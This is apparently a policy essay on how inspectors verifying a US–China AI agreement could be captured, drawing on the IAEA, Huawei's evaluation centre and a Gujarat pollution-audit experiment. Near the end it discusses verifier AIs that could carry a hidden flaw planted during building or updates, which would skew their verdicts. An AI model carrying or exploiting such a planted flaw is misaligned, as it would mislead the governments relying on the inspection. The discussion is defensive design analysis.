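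Iran has made complaints of this kind about the IAEA. From 2005 the United States and other governments gave the agency documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead, which Iran called forgeries. In 2008 the agency told its Board that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies, so Iran had to answer evidence that its own experts could not examine properly. By 2011 more than ten member states had supplied information. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, and that it had no credible signs of weapons work after 2009.

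Iran had a fair complaint about the procedure, though that doesn't make the documents false. The agency also had its own evidence from interviews, purchases and inspections, and it did not accept tips uncritically. In early 2003, for example, the United States gave it documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency soon established that they were forged, and its head told the Security Council in March, less than two weeks before the war.

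The Niger documents contained names and dates that the agency could compare with public facts. A tip that a rival is training a forbidden model somewhere in a large city would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to search for the model. A state could use the inspectors to spy on its rival by sending many such tips.

An AI inspectorate could reduce this dependence by choosing a fixed share of its visits at random and by building the kind of public database that Krawec recommends. Random visits would make the inspectorate look fairer, but they are less likely to find anything. The inspectorate could also insist on telling an accused state what the evidence was, but intelligence agencies would then share less, for fear of exposing their sources.

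### Inspectors on the company's payroll

Many auditors are paid by the organisation they audit. The centre in England where specialists examined Huawei's equipment for the British government was an unusually open example, because Huawei owned it and employed its staff.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee said it had assumed that GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, controlled the centre. It warned that a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to appear to. The UK Government promised a review in its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013).

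The review kept the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll. According to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), officials thought this was the best way to keep full access to Huawei's code and engineers, because Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have made access harder for outsiders. But GCHQ would now lead the selection of senior staff, and a new oversight board would check the centre's work and independence every year, with GCHQ as chair and Huawei as deputy chair.

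The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had helped to ensure that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later the board could give only limited assurance, and in 2019 it blamed poor engineering for the problems, not interference by the Chinese state, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019). Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) responded that finding these problems showed the arrangement was working properly.

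*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), which covers 2020, still described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, and every board member approved it, including the one from Huawei. According to the report, outside auditors found that the centre operated independently, but they also found smaller problems, such as six of nine hardware deliveries arriving late. The board complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the British government's choice of products to test. An inspected party can use delays and contracts to steer an inspection without asking anyone to lie.

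The centre's critical reports are evidence against capture, but they do not show that payment by the inspected party is harmless, because British officials vetted the staff and approved the programme of work, and Huawei wanted to keep selling in Britain. The United States and China would have much less influence over each other's companies. A Chinese official, for example, could not expect to choose who worked in an American laboratory's testing centre.

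Pressure on an inspector can also come from outside the arrangement. American trade sanctions on Huawei reduced the centre's output, and in November 2020 its owners moved it into a separate company to keep it running. That July, after reviewing the effect of the sanctions, Britain had decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing who pays an auditor changes what the auditor reports. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit,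 less than taking all the measurements would usually cost.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. By random choice, 240 kept the old system and 233 received a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
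- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise checks at factories under the old system. For soot and other fine particles, auditors had put 73% of these factories just below the legal limit, in a range where the engineers found only 19%. The auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Honest errors would have scattered around the true values, so the clustering just below the limit was strong evidence that auditors had invented results. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

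The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. But auditors under the new system still reported 39% of factories as just below the particle limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

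Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not separate their effects. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this was not a randomised comparison. The researchers also warn that auditors and the engineers checking them might start to collude over time. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software that prevents auditors and officials from choosing who audits whom.

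### When nobody can assign the auditor

A government regulator could impose these changes on the factories, but the United States and China have no authority above them that could choose their inspector, set the fee or cut off their electricity. Roughly three in ten factories also failed to file an audit in each year of the experiment, and a state can refuse an inspection more easily than a factory can.

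Rival states could still agree to some of the changes in advance. They could jointly approve a pool of inspectors and assign them at random. Each state could contribute half of the random number, as in the design for the data-centre gateway, so neither would have to trust the other to make the draw. They could also pay fixed sums into a common fund. The money can even come from the inspected state, as UNMOVIC's did, provided that the state has no control over who receives it.

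Choosing inspectors at random is better at preventing false reports than at preventing leaks. Suppose a pool has 60 inspectors, six of whom secretly work for one of the rivals, and five are chosen at random for each visit. The chance that a team has a corrupt majority is about 0.5%, so false reports are unlikely if the team decides by vote. But the chance that it includes at least one corrupt member is 42%, and one person may be able to steal a secret.

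States usually insist on a right to reject individual inspectors, and Iran used this right in 2023 to bar several experienced ones. If the right were unlimited, a state could remove the most capable people from the pool until drawing inspectors from it no longer prevented capture. The agreement could limit each side to a few rejections a year, though a state might then have to admit someone it sincerely believed was a spy.

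Repeat inspections also carry over to AI, but imperfectly. If a second team repeats 20% of visits, an inspector who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. A smokestack may still be emitting the same pollution ten days later, but a training run may have ended, so the second team would need stored records, with digital fingerprints taken at the time to show that nobody had altered them. The second team would also see the same secrets as the first, so a 20% repeat rate would mean a fifth more opportunities for a leak.

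Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour only where the regulator punished severe violations. If neither rival would respond to a finding, even an honest inspectorate would probably not change how either behaved.

### What protection costs

Fixed contributions, paid in advance, would weaken the financial threat that Bustani described. An agency that spends $100 million a year and holds a reserve of the same size could lose a member that pays a quarter of its budget and continue at full strength for four years. But members could no longer cut funding to an agency that really did waste money.

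Limiting the agency's head to a single fixed term would remove the temptation to please governments in order to be reappointed. The members could also allow dismissal only after a hearing before independent judges, held while the head was still in office. At the OPCW, the ruling on the head's dismissal came fifteen months later, too late to protect the agency. With these rules, the members would sometimes have to keep an incompetent head for longer, and they would lose good ones when their terms ended.

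Mixed teams make it harder for an inspector to plant a device, because a rival's inspector is watching, but they also bring more people into the building who might steal something. If every member must sign a report, one side can block it, as happened in Korea, so members need a right to publish a dissent.

Inspectors who hope to work for an AI company may be reluctant to offend it, and the higher pay there makes such jobs more tempting. An agency could forbid inspectors to join the industry for two years after they leave. If 20 inspectors left each year and the agency paid each of them $1 million a year for those two years, the ban would cost $40 million a year. Without compensation, few good engineers would apply to be inspectors.

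Published criteria let outsiders check whether a verdict follows from the rules. But with published criteria, anyone trying to cheat can also see where the limits are, and a corrupt inspector can see which result to invent. The auditors in Gujarat, for example, knew the legal limits and wrote down figures slightly below them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state may keep part of any sample that inspectors take, so it can challenge a false laboratory result. For an AI model, the two governments could lock an encrypted copy of the weights in a neutral place and require both governments' keys to open it. If each government kept its own copy, the state relying on the inspection would have the other's model. An appeal panel could repeat the test on the locked copy, but spies would also have another copy to steal.

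A right of reply protects an honest state from mistakes and planted evidence, but it also reveals to a guilty state what the inspectors know and gives it time to hide other evidence. Inspectors could limit this risk by sealing the evidence they have before making an accusation and setting a short, fixed deadline for the reply.

Secrecy can also hide the capture of an inspectorate. Reporters learned about the spying through UNSCOM because officials talked, and outsiders could judge the Huawei centre because its board published its findings. An AI inspectorate would need far stricter secrecy to protect weights and training methods, which would also stop outsiders from noticing that someone had captured it. The rivals could appoint a few people to receive complaints from staff and examine the original evidence, but those people would become valuable targets for spies.

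### Which inspector is most at risk

The four kinds of inspector that the rivals might choose have different weaknesses. These ratings are judgements from the cases above, not measurements.

| | International agency | Neutral state | Sealed facility | Verifier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use by an intelligence service | High if governments lend staff and equipment | High if the state is one rival's ally | Moderate, with few people to recruit but many secrets in one place | Low during inspections, high while people are building it |
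| Pressure on leaders and money | High, from the largest contributors | High, through trade and security ties | Moderate, through the host and suppliers of parts | Moderate, through whoever approves updates |
| Dependence on states' intelligence | High when searching for secret sites | High, with few sources to compare | Low, because it examines only what arrives | Low, for the same reason |
| Dependence on the inspected side for money or supplies | Low if contributions are fixed | Moderate, if it wants investment or chips | High if that side's companies supply the machines | High if that side's companies supply the model |

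An agency that borrows staff is the most vulnerable to spying, because it sends many people and devices to many places. UN-style contracts would help, but they would leave fewer experts to choose from. An agency that searches for secret data centres would also depend most on intelligence. It could compare tips from many members, though, while a neutral state might get most of its tips from one ally.

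A neutral state is probably the inspector most vulnerable to economic pressure. If a member withholds its contribution to an agency, other members can make up the difference, but nobody would replace a neutral country's lost exports. Several neutral states working together would be harder to threaten, though slower to agree on a finding.

Bribes and job prospects can't influence sealed facilities or verifier AIs, but both are vulnerable because they depend on suppliers. A few companies, mostly in the rival states, make the best chips and models. In Google's double-blind trial, for example, the company under test also ran the cloud that hosted the test.

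Someone could corrupt a human inspector on any visit, but would have to reach a verifier AI while it was being built or updated. The rivals could therefore concentrate their guards and reviewers on those periods. But a hidden flaw planted then could affect every later verdict, and frequent updates would create more chances to plant one.

A captured machine also has no colleagues who might notice a problem and report it. The rivals could have human inspectors repeat a random share of its work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and let them publish how often their results differed from the machine's. A few people would then learn some of the secrets the machine was supposed to protect.
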